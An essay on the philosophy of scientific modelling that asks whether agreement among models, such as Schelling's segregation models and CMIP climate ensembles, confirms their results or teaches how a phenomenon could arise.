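His more recent paper proposes rules for changing one's confidence after each derivation. Deriving R from a new set of assumptions raises the probability that each assumption in the set is needed for R. Deriving R without a certain assumption lowers the probability that it is needed, often to zero. The modeller learns most by removing an assumption that seemed likely to be responsible for R, and almost nothing by removing one that everybody already thought irrelevant. Repeating the same derivation is no use, though repeating an experiment may well be useful.

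These rules are sensible, but they measure whether the core is necessary for the result. A robust theorem is the claim that the core is sufficient, other things being equal. Oxygen, for example, is necessary for a fire but not sufficient. To support the theorem, a modeller also has to show that the result doesn't require any of the remaining false assumptions.

### Ruling out rival explanations

Jonah Schupbach's *Robustness Analysis as Explanatory Reasoning* (2018) gives an account of robustness that doesn't require independence. Its main example is Brownian motion. In 1827 the botanist Robert Brown saw pollen grains moving in water with no obvious cause. Some people attributed the motion to a sexual drive in the pollen. Albert Einstein later proposed that water molecules were hitting the grains, and Jean Perrin tested this by producing the motion with many different materials and liquids.

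On Schupbach's account, a new observation adds support for an explanation if it discriminates between that explanation and a rival that earlier observations didn't rule out. Suppose that, after seeing pollen move in water, a scientist assigns a probability of 25 per cent to the explanation that molecules move it, 50 per cent to a sexual drive, and 25 per cent to other explanations. The scientist then puts mineral dust in the water. The dust must move if molecules are the cause, can't move if the cause is sexual, and has an even chance of moving otherwise. If it moves, the probability of the molecular explanation rises to 0.25/(0.25 + 0.125), or 67 per cent. Pollen from another plant would also have moved under the sexual explanation, so using it instead of dust would have raised the probability only to 29 per cent.

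Schupbach measures how strongly a hypothesis H explains an observation E with the formula

[P(H given E) − P(H given not-E)] / [P(H given E) + P(H given not-E)],

which runs from −1 to 1. He requires H to explain the new observation with a strength close to 1, and the rival to explain its absence equally strongly. The dust meets both requirements exactly. If it stays still, the molecular explanation is false, and if it moves, the sexual one is.

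Schupbach also applied the account to models. A modeller may suspect that a false assumption produced a result. If the modeller replaces the assumption and still gets the result, this eliminates that rival explanation, just as the moving dust eliminated one.

Lehtinen objects that Schupbach's conditions are too strong. They require someone who accepts H to be almost certain of the new result before deriving it. Lehtinen thinks this is possible only if the modeller already regards the replaced assumption as irrelevant, which would leave little to learn. But this seems to confuse how strongly the modeller expects the result if H is true with how strongly they expect it overall. The scientist with the dust was certain that it would move if molecules were responsible, but gave it only a 37.5 per cent chance of moving overall. A modeller can likewise be sure of a result assuming that the core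 produces it, while being very unsure whether the core does.

In *Robustness Reexamined*, Harris (2025) makes a more basic objection. She accepts Schupbach's account of Brownian motion but denies that it works for models that make incompatible assumptions about the same target, if the aim is to learn what is true of the target. Water molecules can explain why real dust moves. But if a disease disappears from two simulations after a treatment, the fact that the treatment works in real life can explain this only together with the claim that both models are adequate, meaning that their results show whether the treatment works, and not by luck. Similarly, a person's weight explains the number on a scale only if the scale works.

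Harris then presents a dilemma about two models that represent the same process in incompatible ways. If the modeller thinks the difference matters, at most one can be adequate without luck, so the claim that both are adequate has probability zero. If the modeller thinks the difference doesn't matter, the models were bound to agree, and no rival explanation predicts that they would disagree. Harris adds that not knowing whether the difference matters doesn't help, because Schupbach's conditions fail either way.

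This last step looks mistaken. A driver who is certain that the tank is full has no use for a fuel gauge, and neither does one who is certain that it's empty, but a driver who isn't sure can learn a lot from it. Suppose that the first model has yielded R, and the modeller considers three explanations:

- R is true and both models are adequate (30 per cent).
- An assumption peculiar to the first model produced R, and the second model won't yield it (40 per cent).
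- A flaw common to both models produces R in each of them (30 per cent).

If R has an even chance of being true under each of the last two explanations, its overall probability is 30 + 20 + 15 = 65 per cent. If the second model also yields R, this eliminates the peculiar assumption and leaves the other two explanations with 50 per cent each, so the probability of R rises to 75 per cent. As Schupbach said, the modeller has learned something by eliminating a rival explanation.

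But Harris is right that the modeller needs some reason to think the models can be adequate, and agreement alone doesn't provide one. If the first explanation had started with a probability of zero, R would have had a probability of 50 per cent both before and after the second model. In the original example, any number of further models with the same flaw could not have raised the probability of R above 75 per cent.

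Harris also describes how agreement can confirm a result without anyone having to explain it. Suppose that exactly one of three people in a room saw a murder, and that the other two will guess independently between two equally likely suspects. The first person names the butler, which raises the probability that he did it from 50 to 67 per cent. The second agrees, and the probability rises to 83 per cent. If the third also agrees, the butler must be guilty, because one of the three is the witness.

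This is the favourable case in Orzack and Sober's argument, in which someone knows that the set contains a true model but not which one it is. Modellers may be able to approach this case without a completely true model, since they only need one that is adequate for the question at hand. But they have to know roughly what an adequate model could look like and how much of the range of possibilities their models cover. If the models are too similar, the set may not include an adequate one.

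### What each side can still claim

Orzack and Sober can still claim that agreement is no substitute for observation. Each defence of treating agreement as evidence of truth needs evidence from outside the set of models: that the mathematics suits the subject, that the models' shared core describes the target, that the models have been right about other things, or that at least one of them is adequate. Odenbaugh and Alexandrova can add that a false assumption common to all the models limits how much their agreement can show. A scientist who finds that twenty models agree should therefore check which assumptions they share before considering how many there are.

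The defenders can claim that agreement sometimes raises the probability of a result. It does when modellers have independent evidence for the core, seriously suspect that a false assumption is producing the result, and still get the result after replacing that assumption. The increase may be small, and the result may remain improbable. Without any evidence for the core, agreement can show at most what would probably happen if the core were true.

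## What does agreement teach about how a phenomenon could arise?

In a thesis, O'Reilly accepts that agreement among models never makes a prediction more probable, but proposes that scientists who look for robust results learn how a phenomenon could come about. Le Bihan supervised the thesis and Duwell sat on its committee, so the proposal was not developed independently of people who work on the framework it applies.

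Someone with modal understanding of a phenomenon knows how to navigate the structures that could produce it. The argument is that this skill is worth having for its own sake and robustness analysis gives scientists some of it, so robustness analysis is valuable even if it confirms nothing. O'Reilly concedes that this doesn't solve Orzack and Sober's problem, because it doesn't explain how to infer a fact about the world from agreement among models.

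O'Reilly defends the claim about skill separately for each of Le Bihan's three levels. At the basic level, agreement gives scientists a reason to look for what the models have in common, which may be a structure that can produce the phenomenon. At the next level, agreement is itself a relation among models. Orzack and Sober objected that models may agree only because they share some mathematics. O'Reilly replies that shared mathematics is a feature of the possibility space, so scientists who discover it learn something about that space. At the highest level, all possible models of the phenomenon might share a property, and anything without that property would then lie outside the space. O'Reilly considers this an extreme and unlikely case.

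The claim about relations among models is the easiest to establish and the least informative. Someone who hears that nine models agree knows a relation among them but can't yet say what would happen if things were different. For that, they need to know why the models agree, since the models may all contain the same mechanism or may reach the same result by different ones.

### Two ways to divide a board

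Schelling's model of segregation has relatives of both sorts. *Segregation That No One Seeks* (Muldoon, Smith and Weisberg 2012) describes a version in which a counter's neighbours are those on the eight squares around it. The counter stays where it is if at least 30 per cent of its neighbours are of its own kind, which means at least three if all eight squares are occupied. Otherwise it moves to the nearest empty square.

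The counters could all be content on a mixed board. If the two kinds alternate like the squares of a chessboard, a counter in the middle has four of its own kind among its eight neighbours, one at the edge has two out of five, and one in a corner has one out of three, so every counter is above 30 per cent. But their moves rarely produce this pattern. A counter with three of its own kind among eight neighbours is content until one of the three leaves. It then has two out of seven, or 29 per cent, so it leaves too, which may unsettle others of its kind. Each departure makes the old neighbourhood more uniform, and each counter stops only where it has enough of its own kind around it. The moves continue until the board has separated into blocks.

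Modellers can easily change the details of Schelling's model. *The Varieties of Schelling Model Experience* (2025) lists the population density, the number of like neighbours a counter needs to stay where it is, the rule for picking its new square, the starting arrangement, the size and edges of the board, the neighbourhood size and the relative sizes of the two groups. The groups segregated in every earlier model of this type that Muldoon and colleagues knew of.

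Zhang (2004), in *Residential segregation in an all-integrationist world*, showed that segregation can emerge and persist even when everyone would most like a neighbourhood that is half black and half white. Schelling (1971), in *Dynamic Models of Segregation*, had already described one way this could happen, in which people like integration but dislike being outnumbered. Any mixture other than an even split leaves one group outnumbered, and if that group leaves, the neighbourhood ends up all one colour.

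Muldoon and colleagues went further and built a model whose agents want to be in the minority. They placed 498 agents of three types, 166 of each, at random on a grid of 35 by 35 squares whose opposite edges join up. An agent is content only if its own type makes up less than a third of the agents it can see. Otherwise it walks up to ten squares in a random direction and tries again. All agents see equally far. The modellers varied this distance from one square to the whole board and ran the model 100 times at each distance.

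When agents could see at least five squares in every direction but not quite the whole board, those of the same type always ended up in clusters, although one would expect such agents to mix thoroughly. An agent that can see eight squares in every direction sees about 80 others. It is content with 26 of its own type among them, even if all 26 are right beside it. Agents close together see nearly the same area, so those of the same type tend to be content or discontented together. In one typical outcome, the clusters of each type were about 13 squares apart, so an agent inside one cluster saw little of the next. An agent halfway between two clusters of its own type would see most of both, find too many of its own type, and move.

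Both models end with a divided board, and nobody could tell from the result that the mechanisms differ. The difference appears when the modeller changes how far the agents can see. If they see only the adjacent squares, Schelling's counters still form lasting blocks, but the agents who want to be in the minority form only tiny clusters that soon dissolve. If they see the whole board, neither model produces segregation, but for opposite reasons. Schelling's counters, if there are equally many of each kind, are all content because half the population is like them, so they stay where they started. In the other model each type is a third of the population, so no agent is content and none of them settles.

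The many variants that share Schelling's chain reaction therefore point to one way segregation could arise, and show that this process doesn't depend on the details of the board. The model of Muldoon and colleagues points to another. They doubt that any real population has the preferences they gave their agents, so their model adds a possible cause of segregation rather than a likely one.

The kind of agreement a scientist needs depends on the phenomenon. According to an argument from the philosophy of evolutionary biology, some phenomena occur in such different systems that no single mechanism could be responsible for all of them. A general how-possibly explanation of such a phenomenon requires several models with different mechanisms. Other phenomena arise repeatedly from different starting points, and a model has to reproduce this too. If Schelling's counters separated only from one special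 starting arrangement, the model couldn't explain why cities with very different histories are segregated. In both cases, a model or group of models must be robust to explain the phenomenon, even if robustness doesn't make the phenomenon more probable. The argument doesn't extend to assumptions that modellers make only for convenience, such as joining the edges of the grid. Those assumptions don't represent anything in a city, so replacing one doesn't reveal another way for a city to become segregated.

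### A longer list of suspects

Schelling knew that his mechanism was one of several. He left out organized exclusion, such as a church that refuses to admit one group, and sorting by income, which separates two groups if one is poorer, even if nobody cares about colour. Information can also separate groups. If people of each colour attend their own church and advertise rooms on its notice board, they will rent from fellow churchgoers without intending to exclude anyone. Schelling wrote that his own subject might deserve only third place, after organized and economic segregation.

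*The Schelling Model* (2012), an entry in an online notebook, takes a harsher view, describing the model as extremely beautiful but unrelated to how racial segregation began in America. If this is right, it is not obvious what anyone gains by adding Schelling's mechanism to the list.

Ylikoski and Aydinonat (2014), in *Understanding with theoretical models*, argue that we should judge a theoretical model as part of a cluster of models, by what it adds to a menu of possible explanations. They distinguish causal scenarios from causal mechanism schemes. A scenario is a particular history, such as how one street in Chicago changed after two families sold their houses. A mechanism scheme is an abstract outline of how one kind of cause can lead to one kind of effect, and it can underlie many scenarios. Schelling's chain reaction is a scheme that could also underlie a scenario about men and women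 in a workplace.

A scheme can improve an explanation even if it doesn't describe the actual cause. Suppose a historian wants to know why the two groups in some city live apart, and can think of only three causes: exclusion by landlords, differences in income, and strong hostility between the groups. The records show that landlords let to everyone and that incomes were equal, so the historian concludes that the groups were hostile. After reading Schelling, the historian can no longer draw this conclusion, because mild preferences could have had the same effect. The historian now has to find out how people felt about their neighbours. If they were hostile, the original explanation is correct, and the historian has much better grounds for it than before. Aydinonat (2007) made a similar point in *Models, conjectures and exploration*, calling the account based on Schelling's board a partial potential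 explanation that improves the chances of explaining particular cases well.

Agreement between different mechanisms is most useful for learning how a phenomenon could arise. Schelling warned that one usually can't infer people's motives from the pattern they produce together, and each further mechanism that produces the same pattern strengthens his warning. Variants that share the same chain reaction add much less to the list of possible explanations, but they can show that an explanation already on it applies to more kinds of city.

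### Understanding a model and understanding a city

O'Reilly follows Duwell in filling the possibility space with representations, which invites the objection that scientists who study agreement learn only about their models. In *External Representations and Scientific Understanding*, Kuorikoski and Ylikoski distinguish understanding a model from using it to understand a phenomenon. People understand a model if they can tell how its results would change if they changed its assumptions. They understand a phenomenon with the model's help if they can draw correct what-if conclusions about the phenomenon itself. Someone who plays with a model for long enough will understand it better. This may later help them understand the world, but it may also give them only the feeling of understanding. Kuorikoski and Ylikoski cite psychological studies in which people overestimated how deeply they understood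 things.

Modellers can go wrong here without noticing. As Kuorikoski and Ylikoski point out, a model of segregation may contain no housing agencies. A researcher who applies its results to a real city assumes that the agencies make no difference, but may never have stated this assumption because it isn't part of the model. The economist Robert Sugden thinks that models such as Schelling's describe imaginary worlds and that only inductive inference can connect these with the real one. In his view, the inference is stronger the more credible the model is as an account of what could have been true.

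The best reply to the objection is that comparing models can lead to a testable claim about the world. The two segregation models suggest that if people cluster even though they want to be in the minority, they must know about a wider area than the houses next door. A survey could find out how much households know about the rest of their district before they move. The agreement alone, that both models end with a divided board, doesn't lead to any such claim. The objection therefore succeeds against bare agreement, which is all that O'Reilly's second level requires, but it is weaker against an explanation of the agreement. Even then, a modeller needs some reason to think that households resemble the agents in the relevant respects.

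### Could a pen fall as Aristotle thought?

O'Reilly includes both Newton's mechanics and Aristotle's physics in the possibility space for a falling pen, and writes that such models teach us how the pen could fall in the real world. This can't be right for Aristotle's physics. If pens fell because the element earth moves towards its natural place at the centre of the world, a pen dropped on the near side of the Moon would rise towards us. But objects that astronauts dropped there fell to the Moon's surface.

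Le Bihan's wide sense of "possible" includes Aristotle's physics. But people who ask how a pen could fall, or how a city could become segregated, usually want to know what could happen in this world. If two theories agree that the pen falls, but one of them describes something that can't happen in this world, they don't give us two ways the pen could fall here.

O'Reilly can answer this, because the framework lets a scientist's goals determine which representations are adequate. A historian of physics can include Aristotle's theory, and an engineer can leave it out. This is sensible, but the engineer can't simply require that a theory be true. That would also exclude Newton's, because gravity isn't a force according to general relativity, which O'Reilly lists as a third representation of the fall. A better condition is that the theory lead to correct what-if conclusions, which are what understanding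 consists of in Kuorikoski and Ylikoski's account. Newton's theory gives the right answers about heavier pens and pens on the Moon, and goes wrong only in extreme conditions or very exact measurements, whereas Aristotle's goes wrong anywhere beyond the Earth.

This condition makes modal understanding harder to acquire. Scientists need observations to show that a model gives the right answers about more than the result on which the models agree. Schelling's checkerboard model is harder to assess than Newton's theory because nobody can run a city twice with different preferences. *What are General Models About* notes that philosophers and social scientists value Schelling's model because it provides a possible explanation of segregation, not because it shows how segregation arises in real cities. Meeting the condition takes more than consistency with a few known facts, but it doesn't require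 a full account of one city's history.

### When the shared part is the false part

Models can also agree on a mechanism that can't operate in the real world. The model populations that recover from a thousandth of a fish all do so by growing in proportion to whatever is left. No population in a real lake can grow this way from less than one fish, however many models of the same type do.

A false assumption shared by all the models need not have this effect. Schelling assumed that everyone who is dissatisfied can move. This is false in many cities, where people can't afford to, but it could be true. The assumption therefore limits where the result might apply, whereas the assumption about fractional fish rules out every place.

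O'Reilly could reply that modellers can often replace the suspicious assumption and see whether the result changes. Suppose a critic says that Schelling's mechanism could never work in a city because real homes don't stand on a grid with eight neighbours each. Muldoon and colleagues report that the result survives different spatial arrangements, which answers much of this criticism. The critic should now be more willing to believe that mild preferences could segregate a city.

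But that is a case of confirmation. The evidence has made a claim of the form "possibly (p because q)" more probable, even if it hasn't made it more probable that any city did become segregated in this way. Lehtinen values robustness analysis for showing that a model's core, not the assumptions added to it, is responsible for a result. This is just as useful to someone who only wants to know what the core could do. O'Reilly's view that agreement is valuable without confirming anything is therefore too strong. It may be correct about predictions, O'Reilly's main concern, but scientists also need evidence to learn that something is possible in this world, and agreement sometimes supplies part of that evidence.

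O'Reilly also sets aside Schupbach's account of robustness because it supports explanations and not predictions. This focus on explanation is an advantage for the modal proposal. One rival explanation of a result is that an impossible assumption produced it, and Schupbach's method eliminates rival explanations of this kind.

One convincing model is enough to show that preferences could cause segregation. Agreement among models helps when none is convincing by itself because each contains a different assumption that a critic could reject. But agreement isn't conclusive, since the result may still require at least one of those assumptions.

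### How to rule something out

O'Reilly's extreme case, in which every possible model shares a property, would provide the knowledge that Le Bihan's third level requires. But nobody can examine every possible model, and a property shared by all known models may be absent from the next one found.

For example, modellers had tried many preferences in segregation models before 2012, and the populations that became segregated all had at least some liking for neighbours of their own kind. Someone who surveyed these models could have concluded that segregation by individual choice requires such a liking. But in the 2012 model by Muldoon and colleagues, agents without it still segregate. The earlier models agreed because of which preferences modellers had thought to try.

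A proof can establish a constraint without a survey of models. Schelling showed that if one group insists on making up at least three-quarters of a neighbourhood and the other insists on at least a third, no mixed neighbourhood can satisfy both, because the two shares add up to more than the whole. If the demands are two-thirds and one-fifth, the second group's share must lie between 20 and 33 per cent to satisfy both. These limits hold in any model or city where both groups draw the neighbourhood's boundaries in the same way.

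The condition about boundaries is essential. Schelling imagined a dinner at which men and women sit alternately. If each guest counts themselves and the two people next to them, everyone is outnumbered two to one by the opposite sex. If they count two people on each side instead, everyone is in a majority of three to two. So everyone can be in a majority at once, provided that each person has a different neighbourhood.

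Agreement can still help scientists find a constraint, because a property that recurs in different models is a good candidate for a proof. For example, Räz's theorem about predators and prey followed Weisberg's work on separate models that agreed.

### What disagreement adds

If agreement is valuable because it is a relation among models, disagreement should be just as valuable, since it is also a relation among models. O'Reilly's proposal therefore doesn't explain why scientists should look for robust results in particular.

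In the family of Schelling models, the disagreements have been at least as informative as the agreements. Hayes (2013) describes results that two groups of computer scientists proved about a version close to the original. In some cases, blocks of one colour stop growing long before they are as large as the segregated districts of a big city. Counters cluster across the models, but the extent of the clustering varies, and that extent matters for explaining whole districts. *The Schelling model of segregation*, which presents a computer version, reports that the outcome can change dramatically if households use a different test to decide whether a new home is acceptable, which is a reason to ask how real households decide.

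Scientists learn which factors make a difference when models disagree, and which do not when models agree. They need both to understand a possibility space. If all models of segregation agreed whatever anyone changed, nobody would know how to prevent it. Nobody could apply what they had learned from one city to another if every small change gave a different result. Robust results are especially useful for showing that the same process could be at work in places that differ in many ways. Otherwise, scientists learn from comparing the models, whether or not they agree.

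From a single model, scientists can learn one way a phenomenon could arise and what would alter it. From several models that share a mechanism, they can also learn how much else could differ without affecting the result. From models with different mechanisms, they learn which further evidence would distinguish the mechanisms and which measures would work against more than one. O'Reilly hopes this will help people who have to make decisions without knowing the real causes, by giving them the possible causes as a second-best guide.

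This is a better guide in some cases than in others. A law against discrimination by landlords would remove one cause of segregation but would not affect sorting by income. Raising the poorer group's incomes might not help either. Schelling thought that income differences could first separate two groups, that the separation could make people more conscious of colour, and that their preferences could then keep the groups apart after the income difference had gone. Changing those preferences may also come too late. If everyone in a fully segregated city would accept being in a minority of a quarter, but no smaller, nobody will be the first to move into the other group's district. Before choosing a policy, a city council would need to know what is keeping its residents apart now, which may not be what separated them originally.

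## What does agreement among climate models show?

Governments deciding how fast to cut emissions are in a harder position than the city council, because they have only one Earth and cannot repeat the century. They depend on models, and climate scientists often trust a result more when the models agree on it. Zachary Pirtle and colleagues surveyed articles published since 1990 in six leading climate journals and found 118 whose authors relied on such agreement (cited in Lloyd 2014, *Model robustness as a confirmatory virtue*).

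### How an ensemble comes about

A global climate model divides the atmosphere and the ocean into boxes and uses the physics of motion, heat and fluids to calculate what passes between them. The boxes are typically 50 to 300 kilometres wide, so the model can't represent an individual cloud. Modellers use a parameterization instead, which is a rule that estimates the effect of a small process from the average conditions in a box. A well-known rule from the Swedish meteorologist Hilding Sundqvist gives the cloudy fraction of a box as

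C = 1 − √[(1 − H)/(1 − H₀)],

where H is the relative humidity and H₀ is the humidity at which clouds begin to form. At a humidity of 95 per cent, the box is half cloudy if H₀ is 80 per cent, and 59 per cent cloudy if H₀ is 70 per cent. No single value of H₀ is right for all air, so modellers choose different values, and some use a different formula. Clouds reflect sunlight and trap heat, so these choices affect how much a model warms.

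Since there is no agreed best climate model, scientists compare many in what is called a multi-model ensemble. According to Katzenberger (2025), using an ensemble makes projections more robust and helps to quantify their uncertainty. Most ensembles come from the Coupled Model Intercomparison Project (CMIP), in which modelling centres around the world run their own models with the same inputs and share the results. The inputs for its fifth phase, CMIP5, included a scenario of very high greenhouse gas emissions, RCP8.5, and one of rapid cuts, RCP2.6. The numbers in these names are the approximate extra heating in 2100, in watts per square metre.

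An ensemble of this kind contains the models of whichever centres chose to take part, so it is not a random sample of possible models. Some scientists therefore call it an "ensemble of opportunity". Centres also share code. One group may copy another's program and develop it under a new name, so outsiders mistake it for an independent model. New Zealand's model, for example, shares much of its development with a British one.

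Modellers also tune their models by adjusting uncertain parameters until the results fit observations. Two models tuned to the same observations tend to agree about them, even if they would respond differently to conditions that nobody has observed.

### Families of models

In *Climate model code genealogy and its relation to climate feedbacks and sensitivity*, Kuma, Bender and Jönsson (2022) traced the ancestry of 167 models, 114 of which took part in the third, fifth or sixth phase of CMIP. Few centres publish their code, so the researchers relied largely on scientific literature and the centres' websites. They focused on the atmosphere because clouds account for most of the disagreement about future warming. The magazine Eos reported that they found 12 main families. According to a summary by the Pacific Climate Impacts Consortium (2024), the three largest families supplied 52 per cent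 of the CMIP5 ensemble and about 70 per cent of CMIP6.

Models from the same family can have similar climate sensitivities, meaning that they would eventually warm by similar amounts if carbon dioxide doubled. A model may need thousands of simulated years to settle, so modellers usually estimate its sensitivity from the first 150 years after an abrupt quadrupling of carbon dioxide. The six CMIP6 models descended from one at Britain's Hadley Centre had above-average sensitivities, while a family of five that began at the University of California, Los Angeles, had below-average ones. But sensitivities in the two largest families, with 17 and 14 models, were spread widely around the average, partly because modelling centres tune shared code differently.

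A large family of models can distort an average. Suppose one family contributes six models with a sensitivity of 5 °C, and four other families contribute one model each with a sensitivity of 3 °C. The average is 4.2 °C if each model counts equally, but 3.4 °C if each family does. Kuma and colleagues found a smaller effect in CMIP6. Weighting the models by ancestry lowered the average sensitivity by about 0.25 °C and removed part of the difference between CMIP6 and CMIP5.

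Another approach is to estimate how many independent models an ensemble is equivalent to. Kuma and colleagues cite a study by Christopher Pennell and Thomas Reichler, who compared the errors of 24 CMIP3 models and concluded that they were equivalent to about eight independent ones. If the models' results have a spread of s, the uncertainty of their average would be s/√24, or 0.20s, for 24 independent models, but s/√8, or 0.35s, for eight. Even the larger figure is too small if all the models share an error, because averaging more of them doesn't reduce that error.

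Models may resemble each other because centres have copied a scheme that works well. *Climate model genealogy*, an earlier study of CMIP5, found that most of the models were strongly tied to their predecessors but agreed better with observations than those predecessors did. Weighting by ancestry can therefore give too little weight to a good idea that many centres have adopted.

### Parker's conditions

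In *When Climate Models Agree*, Parker (2011) asked when agreement among models about the future climate would have special significance. She considered whether such agreement could show that a prediction is probably true, justify significantly more confidence in the prediction, or make the evidence for it more secure.

A prediction on which all the models agree is probably true if at least one of them is probably adequate for the question. Scientists could argue that one probably is if the ensemble covered most of the plausible ways to represent the climate, but nobody designs an ensemble of opportunity to do that. They could also point to a record of ensembles getting such predictions right. However, nobody can check a projection for 2100 yet, and reproducing past temperatures is weaker evidence if modellers tuned their models to match those temperatures. The observations used to check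 the models can also depend on models with some of the same idealizations, which may make the ensemble's record look better than it is.

Agreement among climate models justifies more confidence in a prediction if the models are more likely to agree on it when it is true than when it is false. Shared code and shared gaps in knowledge make agreement likely in both cases. A second model can also make the first model's evidence more secure by supporting the prediction even if the first turns out to represent clouds badly, but not if both models have the same defect.

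Parker found that the ensembles of the time did not meet these conditions, a result she called disappointing. She did not conclude that the predictions were false or that governments should wait. Her finding has held up fairly well. Dethier notes that even Elisabeth Lloyd and Eric Winsberg, who defend robustness in other contexts, seem to accept it for hypotheses about the future.

Dethier accepts it too, with an exception for hypotheses that exclude each other. Any model with a sensitivity between 2 and 4 °C also has one between 2 and 5 °C, so agreement among such models can't help scientists choose between those two ranges. It may still favour a sensitivity above 2 °C over one below. This exception seems right, as long as the models don't all share a bias towards high values.

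### What the models show about the last century

Lloyd's main claim is about the past. She compares two sets of simulations of twentieth-century temperatures. The first set, 58 runs from 14 models, included both human influences, such as greenhouse gases and pollution, and natural ones, such as volcanic eruptions and changes in the Sun. The average of these runs closely followed the observed warming of about 0.8 °C. The second set, 19 runs from five models, included only the natural influences. These runs also agreed with one another, but their temperatures were too low in the late twentieth century. Agreement alone therefore didn't show which account was right.

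The successful models share what Lloyd calls a common causal core, the equations for how greenhouse gases absorb and emit radiation. John Tyndall demonstrated this absorption in the laboratory in the mid-nineteenth century. The models differ in how they represent clouds and the mixing of the oceans. Observations are too incomplete to settle which of these representations is best, so many have some support even when they are incompatible with one another.

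The models also reproduce the warming pattern. Greenhouse gases warm the lower atmosphere and cool the stratosphere above it, whereas a brighter Sun would warm both, and measurements show the greenhouse pattern. Lloyd treats each model as a separate experiment on the common core. When the core keeps giving the right results in models whose other assumptions differ and are independently supported, scientists should be more confident that it describes the cause.

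O'Reilly objects that the support comes from well-confirmed physics and that agreement adds nothing. This is only partly right, because Tyndall's experiments showed that the gases absorb heat but didn't show how the whole climate, with its clouds and oceans, would respond. One centre's cloud scheme could have produced the match with observations, but similar results from centres with different schemes make that less likely. Since there is also independent evidence for the core, agreement can provide some confirmation in this case.

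But the match with past temperatures is less impressive than it looks. The climate scientist Jeffrey Kiehl reported in 2007 that models with very different sensitivities all reproduced the twentieth-century warming. The more sensitive models tended to have less total heating, mainly because they included stronger cooling from aerosols, the small particles in air pollution.

Two models can both be right about past warming and still give very different projections of future warming. Suppose that warming equals the extra heating, in watts per square metre, times the model's response to each watt. A model with a response of 0.4 °C and heating of 2 watts warms by 0.8 °C, and so does a model with a response of 0.8 °C and heating of 1 watt. If the heating later rises to 5 watts in both, the first warms by 2 °C and the second by 4 °C.

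The shared result therefore supports the claim that greenhouse gases caused the warming, but not any particular figure for future warming. Lloyd likewise distinguishes explaining from predicting. She points out that exposure to the measles virus explains every case of measles but doesn't predict well who will fall ill.

### Is the cloud scheme responsible?

In *Philosophy and Climate Science* (2018), Winsberg applied Schupbach's method, which eliminates rival explanations of a result, to climate sensitivity. Suppose a simulation gives a sensitivity above 2 °C. The true value may be above 2 °C, but the result may instead come from the large size of the model's grid boxes. A modeller can halve the width of the boxes and run the simulation again. If the result stays the same, the modeller can test another possible source of error by replacing the cloud scheme.

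Harris replies that the first test is of little practical use, because modellers rarely have the computing power for much smaller boxes. Halving the boxes' width quadruples their number and usually requires a shorter time step, so a run takes roughly eight times as much computation. She also applies her dilemma about incompatible models to the cloud schemes. As argued earlier, a modeller who is unsure whether the scheme matters can still learn something by replacing it.

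Another of Harris's examples is more troubling for climate models. An investigator knows that either everyone in a room saw a murder or nobody did, and that they have all agreed to give the same answer. After hearing one of them, the investigator learns nothing from the rest. A similar problem arises when models tuned to the same temperature record agree about that record. Modellers need to know how each model was tuned before they can tell whether its agreement with the others rules anything out.

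Sensitivity in the CMIP6 models ranges from 1.8 to 5.6 °C, so they don't all put it above 2 °C. In its sixth assessment (2021), the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the United Nations body that assesses climate research, nevertheless judged it very likely that the true value is between 2 and 5 °C. It drew on measured warming, evidence of ancient climates, and studies of clouds and other processes. Combining these kinds of evidence comes closer to Winsberg's ideal than swapping cloud schemes does, because a faulty cloud scheme can't have altered the temperature record or the traces left by ice ages.

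### Models that warm too much

The high values in CMIP6 posed a practical problem for the IPCC, which had relied heavily on the ensemble for its earlier projections. Several models were more sensitive than other evidence suggested. In *Climate sensitivity of GFDL's CM4.0*, Winton, Adcroft and colleagues (2020) reported that their American model had warmed too much over recent decades, most likely because it responds too strongly to greenhouse gases.

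Even in its fifth assessment, completed in 2014, the IPCC called the range covering the middle 90 per cent of the models' results only "likely", which in its vocabulary means a probability of at least 66 per cent. It was therefore not simply treating the share of models as a probability. In the sixth assessment it went further and based its temperature projections on a combination of the models, observed warming and its own estimate of sensitivity, though it still used simple averages of the models in some other parts of the report.

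The resulting projections are similar. The table gives warming by 2081–2100, compared with 1850–1900, for each assessment's nearest equivalent scenario. The fifth assessment's baseline was 1986–2005, so its figures here include the 0.6 °C of warming that had occurred by then.

| Scenario | Fifth assessment | Sixth assessment |
|---|---|---|
| Rapid cuts | 1.6 °C (0.9–2.3) | 1.8 °C (1.3–2.4) |
| Very high emissions | 4.3 °C (3.2–5.4) | 4.4 °C (3.3–5.7) |

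The ranges have nearly the same width, but the IPCC rates the newer ones "very likely", meaning a probability of at least 90 per cent. It became more confident even though the models' sensitivities had spread further apart, because it had better evidence from outside the ensemble.

More recent evidence counts against models with low climate sensitivity. In 2025, Gunnar Myhre and colleagues compared models with satellite measurements of the Earth's energy imbalance, the difference between the energy it receives from the Sun and the energy it sends back to space. The imbalance has grown since 2001, and models with sensitivities below about 2.5 °C failed to reproduce the trend. Centres have begun work on a seventh phase of CMIP, which is meant to inform the IPCC's next assessment. Many of its models will descend from those in CMIP6, so the problem of shared ancestry will remain.

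### What scientists cannot rule out

The philosophers Gregor Betz and Joel Katzav think that scientists should read an ensemble as a source of possibilities instead of probabilities. The share of models that produce a result is a poor guide to its probability, because the share can change when nobody has learned anything about the climate. If 8 of 40 models warm by more than 5 °C, the share is 20 per cent. If a centre then submits five more versions of one of those eight, the share rises to 13 out of 45, or 29 per cent.

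Betz thinks scientists should sort outcomes into three groups: those shown to be consistent with what they know, those shown to conflict with it, and those not yet settled. A good model can show that an outcome belongs in the first group. But an outcome that no model produces may still be possible. Most CMIP models, for instance, keep the great ice sheets fixed, so an ice sheet can't collapse in them at any temperature. The range of an ensemble's results is therefore at best a minimum range of what could happen.

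Even on this modest reading, it isn't obvious why anyone should accept climate models' results as possible, because the models are idealized. In *Are climate models credible worlds?* (2015), Betz explored whether they could be credible worlds in something like Sugden's sense. Katzav asks for what he calls real possibilities, which must be consistent with what we know and must also fit the basic way the climate works. This combines the epistemic and objective senses of "possible".

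On this reading, the models that disagree most with the rest extend the range of possibilities. Agreement among the other models can't rule out an outlier's result, but agreement on a result can help to answer Betz's worry. Scientists have little reason to take warming of 5 °C seriously if it appears only with one physically dubious cloud scheme, but they have more if it appears with several very different schemes.

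On this reading, rejecting a model also doesn't rule out the outcome it produced. A model that warms by 5 °C may have exaggerated past warming, which is a good reason to reject it, but another combination of clouds and aerosols might still produce 5 °C. The IPCC made some allowance for this by describing futures with unlikely but very high warming separately from its main projections.

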